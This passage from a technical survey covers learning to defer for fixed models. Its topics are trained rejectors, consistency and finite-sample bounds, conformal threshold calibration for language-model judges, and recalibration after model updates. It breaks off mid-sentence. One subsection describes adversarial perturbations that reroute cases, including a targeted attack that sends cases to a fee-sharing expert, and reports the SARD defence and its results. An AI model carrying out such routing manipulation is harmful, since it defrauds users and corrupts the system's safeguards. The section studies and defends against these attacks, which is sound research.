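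In their main experiments, they set both temperatures to 0.5 and computed losses from the two networks' probabilities rather than from whether their answers were correct. The higher temperature that helps in the example above did worse in one of their tests with a specialist expert. They also compared loss functions for telling the two versions of the data apart. Squared error did best, while the logistic loss was consistently worse and varied greatly between runs.

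### Specialists, noisy labels and rare classes

Trained rejectors improved on confidence thresholds in the three image tests where thresholds failed. When the expert had been trained on all the dog photographs but few others, the rules trained by Jitkrittum and colleagues learned to defer mainly dog photographs. The gains were largest at low deferral rates. Unlike the subtraction rule described earlier, these rules did not need to run the expert on a new image to decide whether to defer.

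With random labels on some classes of CIFAR-100, the trained rules did not defer images where the small network's confidence was very low. The result held on a version of ImageNet with a 60% rate of naturally occurring label errors, where Diff-01 clearly beat the confidence threshold. It also held in a cascade of three networks with one rejector for each step. When many classes were rare in the training data, Diff-01 learned to defer images from those classes.

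Training a rejector helped little or not at all when the expert was good at everything. Jitkrittum and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. If the expert's confidence reflects the true probabilities and the small model is already accurate, a rejector that uses only the small model's output adds almost nothing. And if nothing in that output predicts the expert's errors, the best rejector treats the expert as equally reliable on every input, which is equivalent to using a confidence threshold.

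All these results concern image classifiers from 2023 or earlier, and Jitkrittum and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Comparison with one-stage losses

Narasimhan and colleagues compared both of their methods with the softmax and one-versus-all losses from one-stage training. In a synthetic task with two groups of points, the base model could separate the groups only with a straight line, while the expert could use curves. Across 250 random samples, the trained rejector matched or beat both one-stage losses at most deferral rates. Threshold correction did worse because a straight-line model can't estimate probabilities well for this task.

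On images, when the expert had learned only some of the classes (five of ten in CIFAR-10, 50 of 100 in CIFAR-100, and the dogs in ImageNet), the two post-hoc methods changed order, with threshold correction slightly ahead. Both beat the joint losses at most deferral rates. Their lead was clearest when the system deferred few images, where the joint losses underfit most. With an expert trained on all classes, both methods again beat the joint losses by a wide margin but only matched or slightly beat a confidence threshold.

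These results are good evidence for adding the cost after training the predictor, but weaker evidence about freezing a model trained without the expert's answers, because both post-hoc methods used base models trained with those answers. The comparison also predates the repaired joint losses.

### Robustness tests from 2026

Soen and colleagues tested rejectors on frozen classifiers without such preparation. They used CIFAR-100, a set of colon tissue images (PathMNIST) and a smaller set of skin images (DermaMNIST), and created versions with noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist expert. They trained every rejector 11 times, using the same architecture and inputs as Jitkrittum and colleagues.

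The methods differed little on unaltered data. With half of the images deferred, one pair of networks on CIFAR-100 reached 68.2% accuracy with either a confidence threshold or the density-ratio losses, 67.9% with Diff-01, and 66.7% with the loss by Mao and colleagues. Random deferral gave 64.3%.

The methods performed differently on the altered datasets, where the density-ratio losses came first or second and always beat the confidence threshold. Diff-01, the strongest rival, won on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on the skin images with a specialist, but it failed badly on the tissue images with a specialist. One of the two density-ratio variants also lost accuracy there. No method was best everywhere and each takes only minutes to fit, so a developer has reason to compare several on held-out cases.

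Two features of the set-up limit the comparison. The rejectors were trained on clean data even when the classifiers were not, whereas a company with unreliable labels would probably have to train its rejector on them too. The tested version of the loss by Mao and colleagues also added a penalty of 0.05 to the expert's errors, which makes the weight negative for every case the expert gets wrong, but their theory assumes that weights are never negative. A specialist is wrong on many cases, so this may partly explain why the loss performed very poorly on the skin images with a specialist.

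### Overfitting

A rejector can overfit even when it is tiny by current standards. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a Diff-01 rejector with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. It chose when to defer from a small network to an expert trained on all the dog photographs and 8% of the others. This expert's advantage over the small network was harder to predict than a pure dog specialist's. The rejector's deferral curve was excellent on its own training images but much worse on new ones.

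This network has only 64 units, but with 1,000 possible classes it has 1,011 inputs, and connecting those to the units takes nearly 65,000 weights. It was trained on 10,000 images, or about ten per class, so a few lucky answers by the expert could easily make it overestimate the expert's skill. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving the predicted class out of the inputs or grouping similar classes.

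The target is also noisy. On the company's 400 long contracts, the human's measured advantage is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.033. If the company drew another 400, the estimate would fall below c = 0.05 roughly once in 15 times, and the rejector would then keep all the long contracts. This rejector uses only one yes-or-no feature. One that divides the contracts into 20 types would have about 50 examples of each, so its estimates would be noisier.

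Overfitting doesn't explain every failure. Soen and colleagues suggest it may have caused Diff-01's collapse on the tissue images, but that rejector had only about 2,400 weights for nine classes and was trained on just over 10,000 images. A difference between the training and test images could also have caused the collapse.

### Rejectors for medical models that read only a score

A developer with few expert answers can give the rejector only the model's confidence score as input. The rejector can then be a table, built by dividing the held-out cases into score ranges and comparing the model's accuracy with the expert's in each range. It defers cases in the ranges where the expert's advantage exceeds c.

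CoDoC, described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, added deferral to existing diagnostic models using only the models' scores. A hospital can use this approach without access to a model's weights, and the rejector doesn't have to process the medical images. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* cites CoDoC as a way to combine the strengths of AI tools and radiologists, and pairs its own image model with a decision model to grade liver scarring.

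In that study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the image model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Its Obuchowski index, which measures how well a test ranks patients by stage and equals 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.92 on the internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones.

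## What the theorems guarantee when the model is fixed

A rejector can be the best possible one for its predictor while the two together are far from the best possible pair. In the contract example, deferring the long contracts is the best rule for the fixed model and scores 0.76. The same network, retrained to be right on 95% of long contracts, scores 0.902 with its own best rule. If h₀ is the fixed model, r₀ its best rejector and (h\*, r\*) the best pair, the excess risk of a trained rejector r has two parts:

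$$L(h_0, r) - L(h^*, r^*) = \underbrace{L(h_0, r) - L(h_0, r_0)}_{\text{rejector's shortfall}} + \underbrace{L(h_0, r_0) - L(h^*, r^*)}_{\text{model's shortfall}}$$

Training the rejector perfectly removes its shortfall but not the model's, which is 0.142 here. Researchers use "consistent" for results about the rejector alone and for results about the rejector and model together, so it matters which comparison a theorem makes.

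Soen and colleagues fix the classifier, so their theorems concern only the rejector's shortfall. They prove a general bound for their density-ratio losses that includes an approximation gap, and an exact result for the case where every error counts as 1. They also show that averaging over the possible labels before reweighting the data reproduces the best rule for any c, with the right threshold. The version they train reweights cases and labels together, which is easier to compute but lacks this exact match.

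### Bounds for a particular family of functions

Consistency, as defined earlier, leaves open how fast a rule approaches the best one and what happens when the family of functions is restricted. H-consistency bounds, which Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced for ordinary classification in 2022, address both problems. As *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) explains, such a bound limits how far a function's true loss is from the lowest in its family H, given how far its surrogate loss is from the lowest in H:

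$$L(f) - L^*(H) + M_L(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(S(f) - S^*(H) + M_S(H)\big)$$

L is the true loss, S is the surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value in the family. The function Γ never decreases, and Γ(0) = 0. For the logistic loss, Γ(t) = √(2t). If both M terms are zero and training stops 0.0002 above the lowest surrogate loss, the true loss is at most √0.0004 = 0.02 above its own lowest value. To halve this bound, training must stop four times closer to the lowest surrogate loss.

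M is the minimizability gap. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) writes it in a form equivalent to

$$M_L(H) = \inf_{f \in H} \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{f \in H} L(f, x)\Big]$$

where L(f, x) is the expected loss of f on case x. The left-hand expression needs one function for all cases, while the right-hand one may pick a different function for each. The gap is therefore never negative. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that it is zero when H contains all functions but generally not when H is restricted. It is never larger than the approximation error, the difference in loss between the best function in H and the best function of any kind.

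Suppose training can produce only two versions of the contract network. One is right on 90% of short contracts and 50% of long ones, and the other is right on 55% and 95%. The lower of their error rates is 0.26. If each kind of contract could go to the version that handles it better, the error rate would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The minimizability gap for the error rate is the difference, 0.18.

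### The two-stage bound

Mao and colleagues combine one such bound for the predictor with another for the rejector. Let ε₁ be the fixed model's training loss (such as cross-entropy) minus the lowest in H, plus the minimizability gap for that loss. Let ε₂ be the same quantity for the rejector's surrogate loss, with R as the family of rejectors. For one expert, their theorem is

$$L(h, r) - L^*(H, R) + M_L(H, R) \;\le\; \underbrace{\Gamma_1(\varepsilon_1)}_{\text{model term}} + \underbrace{(1 + b)\,\Gamma_2(\varepsilon_2 / a)}_{\text{rejector term}}$$

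where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values of 1 − C, and C is the full penalty for deferring. With several experts, sums over the experts replace a and b.

In each case, the proof first compares the rejector's decision with the best decision for the given model, and the rejector term covers this difference. It then compares the given model with the best model, and the model term covers that difference.

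A corollary removes the gaps by assuming that H and R are rich enough for their best members to match the best of all functions. With logistic losses in both stages, it becomes

$$L(h, r) - L^*(H, R) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{2}\,(1 + b)\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_2 / a}$$

Once the model is frozen, records of where the model and the expert were right can reduce ε₂ but not ε₁. If the model's cross-entropy is 0.02 above the lowest possible value, the model term is √0.04 = 0.2, even with a perfect rejector. A developer who uses the model through an API usually can't compute this term, because that requires knowing the lowest loss any model could reach on the task.

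The rejector term divides by a, so the bound is useless when a wrong answer from the expert carries a penalty of 1, which makes a zero. If the developer counts an expert error as 0.9 and a consultation as 0.05, then a is 0.05 and b is 0.95, and an ε₂ of 0.0001 gives a rejector term of 0.12. With the logistic loss, a tighter version of the same step avoids the division and gives √(2(1 + b)ε₂), or 0.02 in this example.

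Freezing the model also created an obstacle for the proofs. Earlier proofs needed every score to be free to take any value, but in the version that adds deferral scores to the model's class scores, the deferral scores are compared with a score that training can't change. Mao and colleagues solved this by working with the softmax outputs, because the output for the fixed score still changes when the other scores do.

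The 2022 theorem by Narasimhan and colleagues for their directly trained rejector has the same structure:

$$L(h, r) - \min L \;\le\; \Psi\big(S_h(r) - \min_{r'} S_h(r')\big) + \big(\mathrm{err}(h) - \min_{h'} \mathrm{err}(h')\big)$$

S_h is the rejector's surrogate loss for the fixed model h, err is the error rate of a model alone, and Ψ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The model term is easier to interpret here, since a frozen model whose error rate is five percentage points above the lowest possible adds 0.05 to the bound. Each minimum is over all functions, so this term already includes any error from what the model's family can't represent, and no minimizability gap appears.

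Threshold correction compares the model's reported uncertainty with the expert's estimated error. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a different bound for this method, which adds the estimation error in the model's class probabilities to the estimation error in the expert's error rate. More expert answers reduce only the second error, so if the model is overconfident, even the rejector's shortfall may not vanish unless the developer recalibrates the probabilities.

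### Why joint training can still do better

If the fixed model and its rejector both reach their lowest training losses, ε₁ and ε₂ are zero in the corollary, and no other pair does better. This is consistent with the worst-case gap between joint and two-stage training that Charusaie and colleagues proved, because the corollary assumes that the model's family contains the ideal predictor, which joint training can't improve on. Without this assumption, the minimizability gap stays in the bound.

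The two versions of the contract network illustrate this. For simplicity, the first-stage loss here is the error rate itself, so Γ₁(t) = t. The fixed version is the more accurate of the two on its own, so its excess error within the family is zero, but the gap of 0.18 remains. The best pair has a deferral loss of 0.098. If the version and the deferral decision could both vary by type of contract, the loss would be 0.08, so the gap for the deferral loss is 0.018. Under the theorem, the model's shortfall plus 0.018 can be at most 0.18. The actual shortfall is 0.142, which brings the sum to 0.16.

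The bound is exact in the earlier example with straight lines and the four corners of a square. Some line classifies each corner correctly, but the most accurate single line misses corner D. The gap therefore equals D's share of the cases, which is also what the two-stage system loses.

The rejector's family can have a gap too. A rejector that uses only a confidence score can't treat two contracts with the same score differently, however much data it is trained on. The developer can reduce this gap, unlike the model's, by using a larger rejector or giving it more inputs.

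### When an error-free rule exists

Realizable consistency, introduced earlier for joint training, means that minimising the surrogate yields an error-free rule whenever the family contains one. Mao and colleagues proved it for their two-stage losses in 2023, but only when the penalty for deferring is constant and does not depend on the expert's errors. If that penalty is positive, the total loss can be zero only when the model is always right and the rejector never defers, so the result does not cover systems whose model makes errors.

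Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) state that the 2023 result does not extend to penalties based on the expert's errors. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Contracts of one, two and eleven pages are equally common, and consulting the expert is free. Only the model is right on one-page contracts, only the expert is right on two-page contracts, and both are right on eleven-page contracts. The rejector scores each contract with a linear function of its page count and defers when the score is positive. It could avoid all errors by deferring every contract longer than one page.

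Minimizing the 2023 loss with a separate rejector does not produce this rule. When the model and the expert are both right, the loss rewards keeping and deferring equally, so it is lowest at a score of zero. The eleven-page contracts therefore keep that end of the fitted line close to zero. The fitted scores are about −0.12, −0.09 and 0.10, so the rejector keeps the two-page contracts and gets a third of all contracts wrong. The loss's minimizability gap is about 0.46, far too large for an H-consistency bound to rule out these errors.

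The 2025 paper weights each option by its penalty instead of its success. With one expert, this gives the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2022 for training the decision directly. Contracts that both the model and the expert get right have no weight in this loss. If an error-free rule exists, multiplying its scores by an ever larger number drives the loss to zero, and a rule whose loss approaches zero can't keep making errors. The proof requires a family of scoring functions that allows such scaling, as linear functions and many kinds of neural network do.

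The guarantee is narrower with more experts. Mao and colleagues count the fixed model as one of the options and assume that at most one option is right in each case. Otherwise, some weights in their loss become negative. Strong models usually agree on easy questions, which violates the assumption. On four image datasets with specialised experts, the new loss raised the system's accuracy by 0.17 to 0.81 percentage points over the 2023 loss.

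### What a finite sample guarantees

The bounds above use losses averaged over all possible cases, which a developer can't observe. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove one that starts from a sample of n labelled cases. It applies to a Diff-01 rejector, which predicts the difference between the expert's and the model's correctness. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the trained rejector r̂ satisfies

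$$L(h, \hat r) - L(h, r_0) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{A + E_n}$$

The comparison is with r₀, the best rule for the two fixed models, so the theorem bounds only the rejector's shortfall.

A is the approximation error, the average squared difference between the true gap p_e(x) − p_h(x) and the best predictor of it in the rejector's family. More data can't reduce A. If the rejector's only input is the model's probabilities, A includes the error from ignoring anything else in the case that would help predict the gap.

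E_n is the estimation error from having only n cases. It increases with the largest possible squared error on a case, the richness of the family, and the certainty required (a smaller δ means more certainty). Jitkrittum and colleagues measure richness by the covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every member of the family to be close to at least one of them. E_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the outer square root makes the guaranteed shortfall shrink more slowly, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases when A is zero.

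The resulting bounds are too loose for planning. For a family of only 100 functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and 10,000 labelled cases, the part of E_n due to the size of the family is 4 × 4 × √(2 ln 100 / 10,000) ≈ 0.49. The bound is then at least 1.39, although the deferral loss can't exceed 1.05 when c is 0.05. A developer learns more by running the finished system on 10,000 fresh labelled cases, which measures its deferral loss with a standard error of about 0.005 or less. That test doesn't show how far the rejector is from the best rule.

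Stronger guarantees are possible when few cases have a gap close to c. In the contract example, the gap differs from c by 0.03 on short contracts and 0.05 on long ones, so a rejector must misjudge it by at least 0.03 to make a wrong decision. Under such conditions, and without approximation error, the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues replaces the square root in the H-consistency bound with a linear relation. Bringing the surrogate loss four times closer to its minimum then shrinks the bound by a factor of four instead of two. If gaps close to c exist but are rare, the factor is between two and four.

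### Attacks on the routing decision

All these guarantees assume that nobody alters the cases to influence the rejector. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies small changes to an input that alter who handles it. An untargeted attack moves the case away from the best option, while a targeted attack sends it to one the attacker chooses, such as a specialist who charges per case and shares the fee with the attacker.

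Their defence, SARD, retrains only the rejector. For each option j, which is either the model or an expert, the loss is

$$\Phi(r/\rho,\, x,\, j) + \nu \sup_{\|x' - x\| \le \gamma} \big\|\Delta_j(x') - \Delta_j(x)\big\|$$

Φ is an ordinary surrogate loss, and Δ_j(x) contains the differences between option j's score and the others. The added term penalises the largest shift in these differences that a change of size γ can cause. ρ and ν control the balance between accuracy and robustness. The total loss weights each option by the sum of the other options' penalties.

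They tested it on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of them deliberately weak. The table shows the system's accuracy in percent.

| Rejector | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues (2023) | 72.8 | 17.2 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

Robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points. In a second test, on predicting house prices, both rejectors had the same error of 0.17 without an attack. The worst attack raised it to 0.41 for the standard rejector but only 0.18 for SARD.

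The guarantee for SARD again contains a separate term for the fixed model's excess loss. The analysis also assumes that the model and the experts receive the original input, so an attack changes only the routing. In a deployed system, the altered input would normally reach the model as well, and a robust rejector can't fix a frozen classifier that misclassifies it.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to joint training, where an attack can change the predicted class and the routing together. Its loss considers a separate worst-case change for each class the system could predict and each expert it could defer to. This loss is at least as high as the loss from any single change, so keeping it low also limits the damage from a real attack. Montreuil and colleagues report better robustness on image classification and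 tabular regression, with competitive accuracy on unaltered inputs. Both defences assume a limit on the numerical size of an attacker's changes, which suits images better than text.

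## Setting the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate

The bounds in the previous section compare a rejector with the best possible one, and they depend on quantities that a developer usually can't measure. A more modest guarantee avoids this problem. The developer chooses a target, such as an error rate below 5% among the cases the model keeps, and uses a calibration set to find a confidence threshold that meets it with a stated probability. This requires the model's answers, a confidence score and the correct answers, but not the expert's answers, so it works for a model behind an API.

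### How many cases a target requires

Suppose the developer has already settled on one threshold. It keeps n of the calibration cases, and the model gets k of those wrong. An upper bound b on the true error rate among kept cases is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. The true rate exceeds the bound with probability at most δ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

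If the kept cases contain no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence then requires 59 kept cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At the same confidence, certifying a rate below 1% requires 299 cases, and certifying a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995.

These figures are minimums because they assume no errors. A single error raises the first figure from 59 to 93, and three errors raise it to 153. A perfect record is unlikely unless the model's true error rate is far below the target. For example, a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right. Only kept cases count, so a threshold that keeps a quarter of all cases needs about four times as many labels.

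### Trying several thresholds

Developers normally try many thresholds and choose the one that keeps the most cases. Each bad threshold has a chance of passing by luck, so the risk of a false certificate grows with the number tried. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by that number. The table shows how many error-free kept cases this requires at 95% confidence.

| Thresholds tried | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
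|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 13 | 109 | 554 | 5,558 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 | 7,598 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the number small with a binary search, which they call selection with guaranteed risk:

1. Sort the m calibration cases by the model's confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case, count the kept cases and the errors among them, and compute the bound b. Use δ divided by the number of search steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
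3. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat with the remaining half of the range, then return the last threshold and its bound.

The last threshold may itself have failed, so the developer has to check the bound that comes with it.

They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%, using roughly 5,000 calibration images (hence 13 steps) and a δ of 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the rule kept 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. For a target of 2%, the rule kept 84.7%, with an error rate of 1.49%.

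The correction is valid for 13 thresholds chosen in advance. But the search chooses each threshold using the errors observed at the earlier ones, and the published proof sketch doesn't account for this.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) fixes a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data. It then computes a p-value for each threshold, the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the target. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds.

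Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer a less wasteful procedure, fixed sequence testing. It starts with the strictest threshold, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false certificate can occur only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The developer must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. An unlucky early failure also ends the search, a risk at strict thresholds that keep only a handful of cases. In a test on ImageNet, they excluded thresholds that kept fewer than 25 cases.

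### Conformal risk control

A related method gives a weaker promise and needs less data. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) limit the average loss on a new case. For deferral, the loss can be 1 when the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. If W is the number of such cases in a calibration set of n, the method picks the loosest threshold with

$$\frac{W + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

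The added 1 counts the new case as an error in advance. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

With no errors, this method needs only 19 cases for a target of 5% and 99 for 1%, about a third of the earlier figures. One reason is that the average is over calibration sets as well as new cases. A developer has just one calibration set, and unlike *Learn then Test*, this method doesn't limit how often an unlucky one leads to an error rate above the target.

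The guarantee also covers the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong, not the error rate among kept cases. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and the error rate among kept cases can rise because a stricter threshold can remove correct answers and leave the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 held-out contracts, the model gets 60 of the 600 short ones wrong. For a rule that keeps only the short contracts, conformal risk control computes (60 + 1)/1,001 ≈ 0.061, so the rule passes a target of 7%, although 10% of the answers it keeps are wrong.

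Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail almost completely for losses that can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to such losses when adding or removing one calibration case barely changes the result, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) does so when the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds.

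In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) score each kept answer as −α if it is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, where α is the target error rate. The error rate among kept answers is therefore at most α exactly when their average score is zero or less. An earlier method chose the loosest threshold with a sufficiently low total score on the calibration set. Wang and colleagues construct an example where this method exceeds the target error rate. This can happen because the loosest threshold that passes is often one where the calibration sample had unusually few errors by chance.

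Their repair starts from a threshold already certified on separate data with some margin, and searches only slightly beyond it. If the starting threshold keeps 40% of cases with a 5% error rate, and the target is 10%, the margin is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With 1,000 calibration cases, the more generous of their two conditions lets the search go at most 20 cases further, or 2% of the total. On three question-answering datasets, the method kept more answers than the starting threshold, but it was conservative when the margin was small.

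### Language models that judge and answer

Language-model judges were an early use of these guarantees. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had models predict which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judged first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 under the same rule. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. Fixed sequence testing on 500 human-labelled pairs set the thresholds, with δ = 0.1.

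The models' own probabilities overstated how often people would agree with their verdicts. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with example verdicts representing a different annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The table compares their cascade with GPT-4 alone and with a threshold that met the target on the calibration set but made no allowance for chance. Each row covers 1,000 random splits of the data.

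| Task and target agreement | Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, no allowance | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Cascade, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers, 85% | GPT-4, no allowance | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chat answers, 85% | Cascade, tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold set without the allowance exceeds the target error rate about half the time, as expected of a rule set exactly at the limit. The allowance reduced coverage only slightly here. With repeated prompting, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much on the chat answers as asking GPT-4 once per pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

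More recent work applies the same idea to answering questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound stays below the chosen rate. It works with any uncertainty score. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calibrates a threshold for long answers, and the system makes statements that score below it vaguer instead of withholding them. Across 500 runs per dataset, the error rate stayed close to the target.

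Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three fixed models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, using half of them for calibration. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Despite the title, their method uses the binomial bound above. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the test questions with an average error rate of 7.0%. However, its error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the 500 random splits, more than the 5% allowed.

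The small calibration set, which Salem and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the binomial bound is exact for small samples. Their procedure tests 100 thresholds, each at the full 5% level, and takes the loosest that passes, which is the mistake that the Bonferroni correction and fixed sequence testing prevent. They also measured each error rate on only about 500 answers, so some splits would appear to exceed 10% by chance.

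### What the target leaves out

A rule can meet any target by deferring nearly every question. Gemma-3-4B met the 10% target on average in the same experiment, but answered only 29.4% of the questions. Its confidence was low even on many questions it got right. Errors in the calibration labels can also reduce the share of questions a model answers. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, Qwen3-4B's share fell from 84.9% to 56.6%.

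The target also doesn't account for the human's errors on the deferred contracts, so meeting it doesn't mean that the deferral loss is low. Among the 1,000 contracts, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12% for a rule that keeps only the short ones and 28% for one that keeps everything. At a target of 15%, the developer would defer only the long contracts, which is also the best rule at c = 0.05. At 30%, the model would keep every contract, even the long ones on which the human is better by 10 points. At 10%, no threshold meets the target, and every contract goes to the human.

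An average over cases can also hide a group with many errors. A rule that keeps every answer meets the 30% target even though half of its answers on long contracts are wrong. The direct solution is to set a separate threshold for each group, dividing δ among the groups if all the guarantees must hold together. Salem and colleagues do this for easy, medium and hard questions, and fall back to a broader group when a narrow one has too little data. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate stayed at or below 10% in all 500 splits. However, Qwen3-4B answered 47.8% of the questions instead of 84.9%, and Gemma-3-4B answered only 8.4%.

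### When the cases change

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Salem and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a set in which half the questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the 10% target.

| Model | One threshold | One threshold per difficulty level |
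|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could exaggerate the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

The guarantee can still hold when the test data differ from the calibration data. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from one set of chat models and tested on texts from others, and the guarantee held in more than 90% of runs.

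If the developer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the calibration set can help. Here each hard question would count 0.50/0.33 ≈ 1.5 times and each easy one about 0.5 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weighted version of conformal risk control keeps its guarantee when the weights are correct and the relation between cases and correct answers hasn't changed. They also bound the harm from an unknown change by adding up the differences over all calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, a difference of 0.001 for each is enough to make the bound useless. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops the method further for data that aren't exchangeable.

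A developer can also keep adjusting the threshold as new results arrive. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts upper limits on the costs of AI agents. After calibration on short conversations, a fixed limit meant to hold 90% of the time held 98.8% of the time on long ones, so it was too cautious. Updating the limit after each observation brought the figure to 90.0%. This works for costs because they appear on the bill. The developer of a deferral system rarely finds out whether the answers the system kept were right, and would have to pay someone to check a random sample of them.

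### When the provider updates the model

A new version of the model can invalidate the threshold even if the cases stay the same, and so can a new prompt. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then switched to one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Switching to a formally worded prompt did not require a new threshold.

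*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied how model updates affect the scoring of research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1, version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments remained specific to each one. GPT-5.5 scored more strictly than GPT-5.4, and the two versions disagreed in 33% of cases about whether a proposal fell above or below a fixed cutoff. Adjusting the new scores reduced this to 19%. Although these scores measure quality rather than confidence, a deferral threshold also depends on a stable scale.

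Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the developer should not deploy it. If the order of the cases has changed, the old scores are no longer comparable and the cases must be rescored. If only the scale has shifted, recalibration is enough. For deferral, a fresh calibration set restores the guarantee in all three situations, but a collapsed score can't separate good answers from bad ones, so the system may have to defer everything.

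*Continual Calibration* (2026) finds that guarantees based on an old threshold can fail after fine-tuning before accuracy drops, so monitoring accuracy isn't a reliable way to detect the failure. It also finds that setting a new threshold for each task can restore the guarantees. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which screens the actions of language-model systems, recommends that after any update, developers freeze the new model, collect new calibration cases, recompute the threshold, and then deploy, in strict order. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) also treats recalibration as the standard remedy.

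That order requires the developer to know about the update. Providers offer dated versions of their models, but Zhang and Yang caution that the weights of even these may change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore advises keeping a fixed audit set and rerunning it on a schedule and after any known change of model or settings. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the system's choice between answering, abstaining and escalating differs from the previous version's. This needs no labels, but it can't detect when the system still answers a request and the answer has changed from right to wrong, so some labelled cases remain necessary.

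### Several constraints at once

A hospital might want few errors among the cases the model keeps, a limited workload for its doctors and similar treatment of different patient groups. *Learn then Test* can certify such a combination. For each setting, it computes a p-value for every requirement and uses the largest, so a setting passes only if it passes the test for every requirement. Limiting the workload with a maximum deferral rate rules out deferring every case. If the model is too weak to meet the limits on both errors and deferrals, no setting passes.

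*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* instead looks for the most accurate system that satisfies the constraints. Its options on each case are the possible labels plus "defer". For option a, let u₀(x, a) be the probability that it leads to a correct answer and uᵢ(x, a) its expected contribution to constraint i. The best rule chooses

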